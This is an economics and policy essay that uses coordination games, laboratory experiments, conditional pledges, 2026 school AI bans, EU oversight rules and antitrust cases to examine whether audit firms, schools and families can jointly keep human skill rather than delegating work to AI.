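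In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 from the fourth round on. Of 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the best outcome. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from this and similar experiments. The table shows the lowest choice in each group in the fifth round.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
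|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A simplified version in which people choose only 1 or 7 helps explain the pattern. Choosing 7 earns $0.60 more than choosing 1 if everyone else chooses 7, and $0.60 less if anyone doesn't, so it has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. In a pair, that requires being more than 50% sure of one person. In a group of 15, it requires being about 95% sure of each of the other 14, if they choose independently. In a group of a million, the figure rises to more than 99.9999%.

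The shared audit in which one serious error discredits everyone's work is partly like this. In the profession as a whole, a firm can do better to keep even if some others don't, as long as it expects more than 60% of them to keep. That threshold is the same whether there are five other firms or 5,000.

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested a more forgiving game of this sort. In groups of nine, earnings depended on the median choice, so four people could choose low numbers without reducing the others' earnings. The median choice in the first round was 5, and early choices set a strong precedent. The groups didn't collapse to 1, but only two of the eight ended with a majority choosing 7, the highest number. A profession might likewise settle on some human checking, but less than its members would all prefer.

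### Promises that any firm would make

In these experiments, people had to guess what others would do. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let players announce non-binding plans first. In one game, the safe choice gave a player 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky choice gave each player 1,000 points if both made it and nothing otherwise, so a player had to be at least 80% sure that the other would take the risk for it to be worth taking. Over the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players made the risky choice 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could send a message and 90% when both could.

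The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such promises are worthless in many other stag hunts. In his example, both players get 9 if both cooperate and 7 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who doesn't intend to cooperate gets 8 instead of 7 if the partner cooperates, and so would promise to cooperate anyway. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

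The objection applies to the audit firms. A firm that plans to delegate earns 8 million if its rival keeps and 6 million if its rival delegates, so it gains 2 million if its rival believes a false promise to keep. A firm that plans to keep earns 10 million if its rival believes it and keeps, and 3 million otherwise. Either kind of firm would promise to keep, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind it faces. In the game Cooper and colleagues used, by contrast, a player who planned to make the safe choice had nothing to gain by lying.

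Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept Aumann's logic but doubt his conclusion, and suspect that talk would help a good deal in his game. They call a message *self-signaling* if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and *self-committing* if the speaker has reason to carry it out once others believe it. A firm's promise to keep is not self-signaling, but it is self-committing. If the rival believes the promise and keeps, the firm earns 10 million by keeping and only 8 million by delegating. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise is neither self-signaling nor self-committing. Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling if people decide what to do before they speak, but less so if they speak first.

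Two sets of experiments tested the objection and got different results. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players send messages by computer. Charness had one player in each pair write a message on paper, usually before either player had chosen a move.

| Experiment | Who sent messages | Would someone who didn't cooperate gain from being believed? | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
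|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player | Yes | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, sender chose before writing | One player | Yes | 13% | 38% |

The results of Clark and colleagues support Aumann. Pairs who had both promised to cooperate did so 25% of the time when a player who broke a promise would gain from being believed, and 93% of the time when such a player would not gain. But most of Charness's participants kept their promises and believed other people's. The payoffs alone can't account for the difference, because he also tried the payoffs that had produced 18.5% in the other experiment and got 84%. A single written promise may be more convincing than two simultaneous ones on a screen,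 or the students in Barcelona may have trusted each other more than those in Manchester.

Honesty alone didn't make Charness's participants keep their promises. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but both players cooperated in only 2% of cases. Promises also helped much less when senders had already made their choice, as Farrell had suggested, and by the most cautious statistical test they made no difference. An audit firm that buys an AI system, stops hiring trainees and then promises to maintain human skill is like a sender who has already chosen. Its promise should carry more weight if it makes it before deciding.

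A firm can also reassure its rival by spending money. Suppose it pays 3 million for a training center that is useless if it delegates. Delegating would then earn it at most 8 − 3 = 5 million, less than the 6 million it could have had by delegating without the center. If both firms keep, it earns 7 million. The rival can therefore infer that the firm means to keep. Any price between 2 million and 4 million would work. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found something similar in a later experiment, in which people had to win an auction before they could play a median game. Groups that had paid to play converged on the best outcome, and no group did so without the auction. However, the auction may also have selected the most optimistic players.

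### From a laboratory to a profession

Messages can also help groups larger than a pair. In Blume and Ortmann's experiment, some groups of nine saw a tally of everyone's announced choices before each round. By the end of the minimum-effort game, most members chose 7 in six of the eight groups with messages, but in none of the four without. Of the other two groups with messages, one settled in the middle and one fell to the worst outcome. In the median game, seven of eight groups with messages ended with most members choosing 7.

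Nine people is still a small group. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) used a game modeled on a bank run. When the better choice was risky enough, larger groups always settled on the worse one, but groups of ten did not. The theory had predicted that group size would make no difference. An experiment with a dozen students could therefore make assurance look more effective than it would be among thousands of firms or millions of workers.

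Other conditions in the laboratory also favor cooperation. Participants know exactly what each outcome pays and learn the result within minutes. Audit firms disagree about how good AI is, may wait years for an undetected error to surface, and can't easily see which competitors still check. A promise from nine people in the same room is also easier to judge than a statement from an industry.

However, the laboratory groups were strangers with nobody to organize them. Weber began by observing that large firms and communities do coordinate, although large groups in the laboratory almost never do. Professions have associations, schools and long-standing customs, and many of their members are conditional cooperators who deal with each other repeatedly. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes assurance succeed or fail than of how often it would work in a real profession.

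### When most firms already delegate

A *focal point* is an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. In Schelling's best-known example, people who must meet in New York but have forgotten to say where go to Grand Central Station. A focal point needs no promise or penalty, so it is attractive for large groups. But Farrell and Rabin point out that existing focal points are seldom the best choice, because nobody designed them for the current problem.

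Once most firms delegate, continued delegation becomes the focal point. If 90% of a firm's competitors delegate, it gains 2.5 million by doing the same. To change the firm's choice, a new focal point must convince it that fewer than 40% will delegate and that its competitors' expectations have changed too. A public date for the switch can help. In 1967, Swedish drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning. The law required it, but a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the right had good reason to do the same even without the threat of a fine.

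Audit firms would find such a switch harder. Drivers can change sides in minutes and see at once whether others have. A firm needs years to train a checker, and if it starts on the agreed date while its competitors wait, it earns 3 million instead of 6 million. The firms would also have to agree on how much human work to resume. "No AI" is a clear rule, but it would cost more than most of them want to pay. "Recheck enough files to stay competent" may suit them better, but each firm could interpret it differently.

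Starting small avoids some of these problems. In Weber's experiment, two people began playing the minimum-effort game, and others joined on a schedule, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12. In nine groups, newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round. Three of these groups kept a lowest choice of 7 as they grew to 12 people, and two more kept it at 3 or above for at least two rounds with all 12 people. In five groups that started with 12 people, the lowest choice fell to 1. It also fell to 1 in all three groups that grew slowly but whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results.

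Slow growth can also help a group recover after a failure. In a related experiment, Weber let four participants act as managers and decide how quickly their groups grew. All four grew their groups too fast at first, and effort dropped. Two of them started over with fewer people, added others more slowly, and reached groups of 12 in which the lowest choices were 6 and 7.

Audit firms could imitate this by forming a network whose members share clients and check each other's work, so that a member's payoff depends on what the rest of the network does. Suppose three firms that keep their checkers admit one newcomer. Even if it delegates, only a third of each founder's partners are delegating, which is below the tipping share of 40%, so the founders still do better to keep their checkers. With only two founders, a newcomer that delegated would make up half of each founder's partners. A network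 of 30 firms that keep their checkers could admit 19 newcomers at once and stay below 40% even if all of them delegated. The plan depends on clients being able to tell the network's audits from other audits. If investors distrust all audits equally, the founders are no better off than if they had kept their checkers without forming a network.

Weber's results don't show how to rescue a large group that is already stuck and can't start over, but he suggests that managers could temporarily change the payoffs. In a fully delegated profession, paying a firm more than 3 million a year would make keeping its checkers the better choice even if no other firm did the same. Once more than 60% of firms kept their checkers, and all of them knew it, the payments could stop. Assurance would then be enough to maintain the practice, although it could not have restored it.

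That would fail if firms had a lasting reason to return to delegation. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that a group may repeat a bad outcome because its members are cautious by nature, rather than because of its history. Such a group would return to that outcome after any fresh start. Dal Bó and colleagues found little sign of this in their games. When they paid students in chances of winning a fixed prize, a method meant to remove the effect of caution about money, behavior hardly changed.

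### As AI improves

Now suppose that AI improves. Firms that keep their checkers also use AI, so let d million be the extra gain to firms that delegate, whatever other firms do. T becomes 8 + d and P becomes 6 + d, while R stays at 10 and S at 3. An equal gain to both kinds of firm would raise all four payoffs by the same amount and would not change the game.

The confidence a firm needs before it keeps is now

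(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) = (3 + d)/5.

| d | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed | Loss per firm if all delegate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 60% | 4 | Assurance game |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 80% | 3 | Assurance game |
| 1.8 | 10 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 3 | 96% | 2.2 | Assurance game |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 3 | None is enough | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 3 | None is enough | None (each gains 1) | No dilemma |

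The game is an assurance game while d is below 2, a prisoner's dilemma between 2 and 4, and no dilemma above 4. Assurance becomes harder to provide long before d reaches 2. If d grows by 0.4 a year, the confidence firms need in each other to keep their checkers rises by eight percentage points a year. Firms that are 75% sure of each other will keep their checkers for almost two years and then delegate, even though none has broken a promise or lost trust in the others. After five years, even firms that are certain of each other will delegate.

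Firms also gain less from cooperating as d rises, so they may put less effort into it. In another game that Clark and colleagues tested, the safe outcome was worth 900 points and the better one 1,000. Players had no reason to lie about their plans, yet only about half of them announced the better choice, and most pairs ended up with the safe outcome.

Cheaper AI can raise d by no more than the extra amount that a delegating firm spends on AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the price of using a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Suppose that a firm that delegates spends 0.5 million a year more on AI than one that keeps. A similar price cut would save it nearly all of that money, raising d by about 0.5 and the confidence needed from 60% to 70%. More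 capable AI does not have this limit, because it can also replace work that delegating firms still pay people to do and reduce the errors that lose them clients.

A penalty equal to d would cancel the improvement's effect on firms' choices and restore the original assurance game. If d were 3, a penalty of 3 million would bring the confidence needed back to 60%. A regulator would have to raise the penalty as AI improved, then drop it once d passed 4, because beyond that point the penalty would keep firms at 10 million when they could all earn more by delegating. To judge when d had passed 4, the regulator would have to include in P the cost of rare failures that nobody could catch any longer.

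### As skill fades

Lost skill can change the game in the same direction even if AI stands still. Suppose that checkers are out of practice, so that keeping pays s million less whatever others do. R becomes 10 − s and S becomes 3 − s. When a share x of the other firms delegate, the gain from delegating is

5x − 2 + d + s.

A million lost through fading skill thus has the same effect on a firm's choice as a million gained from better AI. The borders between the games are also the same, at d + s = 2 and d + s = 4, but firms end up with very different payoffs.

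| Change | R | T | P | S | Game | Payoff when all delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves by 3 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | 9 |
| Skill fades by 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | 6 |
| AI improves by 5 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 3 | No dilemma | 11 |
| Skill fades by 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | −2 | No dilemma | 6 |

In the last row, firms would rightly say they prefer universal delegation to universal keeping, because keeping would now bring them only 5 million. But each firm earned 10 million before the skill was lost. An economist who asked only about their present options would find no dilemma and miss the loss of 4 million per firm.

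The table assumes that T stays at 8, but a lone delegator profits from other firms' checking, which gets worse as skill fades, so T could fall too. If T fell by 2 million when R and S fell by 3 million, the firms would still be in an assurance game, but each would have to be about 86% sure that the others would keep checking. Assurance would therefore be much harder to achieve than before.

Skill fades because firms delegate, so a delay can turn a problem that assurance could solve into one that it can't. Suppose that T stays at 8, AI does not improve, and s grows by 0.5 for every year in which most firms delegate. For the first four years, firms would return to keeping if they were confident enough that the others would too, though the confidence they needed would rise by ten percentage points a year. For the next four, they would return only under enforcement. After eight years, firms that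 considered only the coming year would not want to return even together. Over a longer period, a joint return might still be worthwhile, since checkers who practice again can recover their skill, raising R back toward 10. But they would need people to teach them, and after eight years many of the experienced checkers might have retired.

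## Pledges, common rules and bans

Families, professions and governments have tried to restrain the use of new technology with measures ranging from unenforced promises to bans. The results are evidence about which game people are in, because an unenforced promise should hold in an assurance game and fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Promises that wait for others

A *conditional pledge* takes effect only when a set number of people have signed it. Suppose eleven audit firms have all delegated and each earns 6 million a year. They draft a pledge under which signatories must bring back their checkers once eight firms have signed. The table shows what a firm earns by signing and by not signing, assuming firms outside the pledge keep delegating.

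| Other firms that sign | Signing pays (either game) | Not signing pays, assurance game | Not signing pays, dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7.9 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

In the assurance game, signing the pledge never leaves a firm worse off. If too few others sign, nothing changes, and if enough do, the firm earns more inside the pledge than outside it. The pledge also needs no enforcement, since with exactly eight signers, a firm that broke it would earn 7.4 million instead of 7.9 million.

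The threshold has to be high enough that signers earn more by staying than by leaving. A pledge that took effect with six signers would raise their earnings to 6.5 million, but each could then earn 7 million by leaving. With eleven firms, eight is the smallest group that every member would strictly prefer to stay in.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm would rather let the others sign the pledge and stay out itself. If eight others sign, it earns 10 million by staying out and 8.6 million by signing. Requiring all eleven signatures removes that option, because the pledge fails if any firm refuses. Each firm should then sign, but once the pledge is in force, each could earn 11 million instead of 10 million by secretly breaking it. A conditional pledge removes the fear of being the only one to hold back, but it still needs enforcement if firms are tempted to cheat.

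The economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analyzed a similar arrangement in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), in which people offer money toward a shared project and get it back if the offers don't cover the cost. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that, under demanding assumptions about how carefully people reason, such a group will pay for the project whenever it is worth its cost. They needed those assumptions because the project can fail even with refunds, since someone who expects the offers to fall short has no reason to make one.

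Even a small cost of signing makes this problem worse. If the audit firms' lawyers charge 0.1 million to review the pledge, a firm that expects it to fail is better off not signing. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), Alexander Tabarrok proposes that an organizer promise signers a bonus if the threshold is not reached. With a bonus of 0.3 million, a firm that signs a failed pledge ends up with 6.2 million instead of 6 million. In the assurance game, signing is then better whatever the others do, so all eleven firms sign and the organizer pays nothing. In the dilemma, this works only if the pledge requires every firm to sign, so a single firm that dislikes the plan can make the pledge fail, and the organizer then owes the signers their bonuses.

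### Wait Until 8th

The best-known conditional pledge about children and technology is Wait Until 8th, which began in Texas in 2017. Parents who sign promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when American children are about 14, though the child may have a basic phone for calls and texts. The promise takes effect once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed. The organizers then tell the families about one another. Nobody inspects or fines the families.

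More than 100,000 families have signed the pledge, so many parents evidently want others to commit too before they refuse their child a phone. But the number of signatures doesn't show how many of these parents would have waited anyway, or how many gave their child a phone before eighth grade. Without a comparison of similar schools with and without active pledges, the campaign's growth is weak evidence that assurance changes what families do.

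The threshold of ten is also low. In a grade of 100 children, the other 90 may all have smartphones when the pledge takes effect. That gives little reassurance to a parent who would hold out only if most of the grade did. The pledge makes more sense if a child mainly compares herself with a few friends. If four of her six closest friends have signed up, only the other two have smartphones.

A pledge about AI would be harder to keep than one about phones. Parents soon notice when a classmate has a phone, but they can't see whether he wrote his own essay. He can also use AI on a parent's laptop, without a device of his own. Parents who campaign over AI in schools have mostly asked officials for rules rather than other parents for pledges.

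College honor codes come closer to testing restraint that is hard to observe. Students promise not to cheat, and at some colleges they take exams unsupervised. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño (1993), in *Academic Dishonesty*, surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges. Students at colleges with honor codes reported less cheating, and students' own cheating was most strongly related to how much cheating they saw among others. That fits an assurance game, though students who cheat may exaggerate how common cheating is, and honor codes usually come with penalties. Such promises can also weaken over time. In 2023, Stanford University agreed to test supervised exams, after about a century of unsupervised exams under its honor code.

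### The school bans of autumn 2026

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium for children from preschool through eighth grade. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), it covers nearly 600,000 students, or two thirds of the total. High schools can apply for five supervised pilot programs, limited to 50,000 students in total. In one, students use the writing program Quill for no more than 15 minutes a week.

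The policy in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* exempts technology that students need because of a disability. English learners also keep the tools they need, and high school students in career programs may use AI under a teacher's supervision. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not use it for grading or for decisions about students, such as promotion to the next grade.

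Officials enforce the moratorium mainly by controlling software. Schools may use only products the district has approved and may not accept free ones from vendors. The approval process currently checks privacy and security, but not whether a product does students' thinking for them. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, complained that the policy "leaves many questions unanswered" and wanted the district to demand safeguards from vendors. He said in ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) that schools and individual teachers would otherwise have to work out afterward whether their software fits the rules.

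Los Angeles announced its moratorium hours later. It lasts one year and covers about 378,000 students in all grades, but only on district-owned devices, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Software blocks the tools on students' laptops and tablets. The decision surprised parents and even the school board, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026).

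Neither measure stops students from using AI at home. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, notes that students can still open ChatGPT or Claude on their own devices and accounts. This is a large gap because students can most easily hand over a whole task unobserved when doing homework.

Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parents' group, asked candidates for Chicago's school board to sign a pledge that included a three-year ban on generative AI for students and teachers. Koumpilova (2026) reported in *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* that about half of the 45 candidates had signed by September 1. Some other candidates and district officials thought the pledge went too far and would deny teachers useful tools. The group's scorecard, *CPS Board Candidates*, listed one refusal and 21 candidates who had not answered.

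The Chicago pledge has no threshold like the one for smartphones, but a board vote does. A ban covers every school if a majority of members vote for it, and members who vote for a ban that fails have given up nothing. Parents who want a ban but would not act alone can get one through the board without first having to trust one another.

So far, the signatures have not produced a ban. At the end of August, the campaigners counted 12 of the 21 sitting board members as committed, according to their *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting*. Comparing the scorecard with Kelleher's *Chicago School Board Election Results* (2026) shows that Jessica Biggs, who had signed, won the board presidency in November, and that at least five other signers won seats. On December 3, however, district leaders did not commit to a moratorium. They promised only to filter AI summaries out of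 Google Search, which Los Angeles had already done, according to Kelleher's *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (2026). The newly elected board had not yet taken office, but the 12 members who had committed by August were already a majority of the existing board, and the district was still developing a policy to bring to them.

### When the supplier raises the price of refusing

After the bans began, AI became part of ordinary classroom software, which is the problem the filters address. Google's Gemini, for example, can appear when students search on a school laptop, as Axios noted in September in *AI backlash comes to the classroom*. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'America's youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity'* that Google announced in November that schools that turned off its AI tools would lose access to Search. Students, teachers and parents protested outside Google's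 Chicago office on November 11.

On December 1, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Texas. They want the court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a statement from Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations behind the suit.

Such bundling can change the game even if AI gets no better at teaching. Suppose school districts have the same payoffs as the audit firms in the assurance game, and losing Search lowers a district's payoff by 3. A district that refuses AI when all others do now gets 7 instead of 10, while one that accepts it alone still gets 8, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A filter that removes the AI summaries but leaves the search results reverses the change, but someone has to install and update it.

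### What the school bans reveal

Los Angeles schools banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York's blocked it in January 2023, but within months both were moving toward permitting it. The head of New York's schools said he wanted to "embrace" the technology's potential, which suggests that officials changed their minds about whether AI was harmful. They could have done so without fearing other districts, so the reversals don't necessarily show districts giving up restraint because others might, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

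The new bans also began while most other districts still allowed AI. If officials in New York had thought their students would fall badly behind, they would have had reason to wait for the rest of the country. They may have thought that students would learn more without AI whatever other districts did, in which case their district was in neither game. They were also under political pressure. After the city proposed a looser policy in March, thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026).

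The petition doesn't show which game the parents are in, because they would want a common rule in either one. Their behavior at home would be better evidence. In an assurance game, a family allows AI only because most classmates use it. If the school ban convinces the family that most classmates have stopped, it should hold back at home too, where nobody is checking. In a prisoner's dilemma, the family would still let its child use AI for homework, and the child would gain a bigger advantage over classmates who did not.

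New York's rule makes such a test possible because it treats eighth and ninth graders differently. Researchers could ask students in both grades how often they used AI at home before and during the moratorium. A larger fall among eighth graders would support the assurance reading but not prove it, since teachers in the lower grades might also have replaced essays at home with writing in class. If home use rose instead, students might have moved their AI use out of school.

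Ending the moratorium would be another test, like repealing the hockey league's helmet rule. A panel of students, parents, teachers and experts is to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. If the city left the decision to schools and most still kept AI away from younger students, they would not have needed the ban to hold them back. But if schools brought AI back one after another while saying they wished the others wouldn't, they would be acting as if in a prisoner's dilemma.

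### How a rule reassures people

A rule can change behavior even among people who run little risk of a penalty. Suppose 45% of audit firms would delegate whatever others did. The rest have the payoffs of the assurance game and keep their checkers only if fewer than 40% of the others delegate. Without a rule, everyone ends up delegating. Now suppose a regulator has enough inspectors to make a third of the firms that would always delegate comply. The share that delegates falls to 30%, and if the remaining firms know this, they prefer to keep their checkers. The regulator has forced 15% of the profession to comply, and another 55% have followed voluntarily.

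In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi called paying taxes *quasi-voluntary compliance* when people choose to pay because they expect others to pay too, though they know the state will punish some of those who don't. The penalties assure people who are willing to pay that they won't be exploited. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, inspecting some firms would deter only those firms from delegating, because the others would still gain by it.

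Some rules work with hardly any official enforcement. Robert Cooter, in *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998), discussed laws that require people to clean up after their dogs. Police seldom enforce them, but the law gives neighbors the confidence to complain, and owners know it. This works only if people can see who breaks the rule, and an audit firm's clients can't see whether it breaks a rule on delegating work to AI.

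### Requiring a human check

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

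Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and exam grading, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Officials said the technical standards were not ready. Because of the delay, there is no evidence yet from these rules on whether a legal duty can preserve human skill.

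In principle, the duty could help in either game. Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher) make it more costly to delegate without competent oversight. Because of the duty, a firm also knows that its rivals must pay for competent overseers too, and a student knows that employers will still need someone who can do the work. But the duty covers only the uses on the EU's list, which does not include company audits.

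A firm can also obey such a rule without keeping much competence. It might assign one employee to approve 200 decisions an hour after a short course on how the system works. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He warned that requiring oversight can make a faulty system appear safe. A better rule for preserving skill would require firms to test the overseers, for example by slipping known errors into their work and recording how many they catch.

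### Labels for human work

Labels show who still does the work, so they can both provide assurance and change payoffs. In the audit firms' dilemma, a firm that delegates alone earns 11 million, partly because investors can't tell its audits from those that people have checked. If a reliable label let investors tell the difference, and the firm lost 3 million in fees as a result, T would fall to 8 million and the firms would be in an assurance game. Competitors could also count the labels to see whether the profession was near its tipping share.

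Existing schemes rely heavily on trust. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on books whose text they wrote themselves, with AI used only for minor help such as checking spelling. Authors sign an agreement, and the Guild keeps a public register, but it doesn't watch them write. An author who cheats risks embarrassment and a legal dispute. The mark is useful if most authors are honest, but a dishonest author gains more from using it when readers will pay more for marked books.

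Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, publishers must disclose when AI has written a text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This gives publishers a reason to keep editors, though a quick glance may be enough to qualify for the exemption.

Since 2017, American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each public company's audit, and other firms that took part, in a filing that anyone can search. A regulator could require them to add the number of hours people spent rechecking the AI's work. Inspectors would have to verify some of those hours, because a firm that delegated would have an incentive to inflate them.

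### When competitors agree to hold back

Parents can legally promise one another to keep AI away from their children, but competing firms that make a similar promise may break the law. Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts agreements between rivals that raise prices or limit what customers can buy. If eleven audit firms agreed to keep their human checkers, clients might complain that they had conspired to prevent cheaper audits.

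American engineers lost a case of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Their professional society had forbidden members to bid against one another on price, and the Supreme Court rejected its defense that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. Quality standards are much less restrictive than a ban on price bidding, and courts often allow them after weighing their benefits, but firms can't assume that a good purpose will protect them.

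Dutch supermarkets and poultry producers ran into a similar obstacle when they planned to replace the cheapest chicken with meat from birds kept in better conditions. In 2015, the Dutch competition authority estimated that the improvements were worth €0.82 per kilogram to consumers but would cost €1.46, and it objected to the agreement. Audit firms might likewise have to show that clients gained more from human checking than they paid for it, and the main benefit, protection against a rare failure, would be hard to price.

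In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow the development of the most powerful AI. Dunham reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind expressed support within hours. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

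In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed antitrust experts about an exemption. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Both the lawsuit and the survey concern companies that develop AI, not the much larger number that use it, and the lawsuit contains only allegations. Still, audit firms would have reason to worry if they could be sued for public statements of support. Assurance depends on firms telling one another what they intend to do, which cautious lawyers may advise against.

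A government can impose the same restraint without this risk. Anna Tavis, who thinks employers are in a prisoner's dilemma, calls government "the only body that can regulate everyone at the same time". A profession's own board may still face the risk, even if state law created the board. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, after it had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The court held that a board run by members of the profession is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. American audit firms that wanted a common rule on human checking would therefore be safer asking an independent regulator to write it than writing it themselves.
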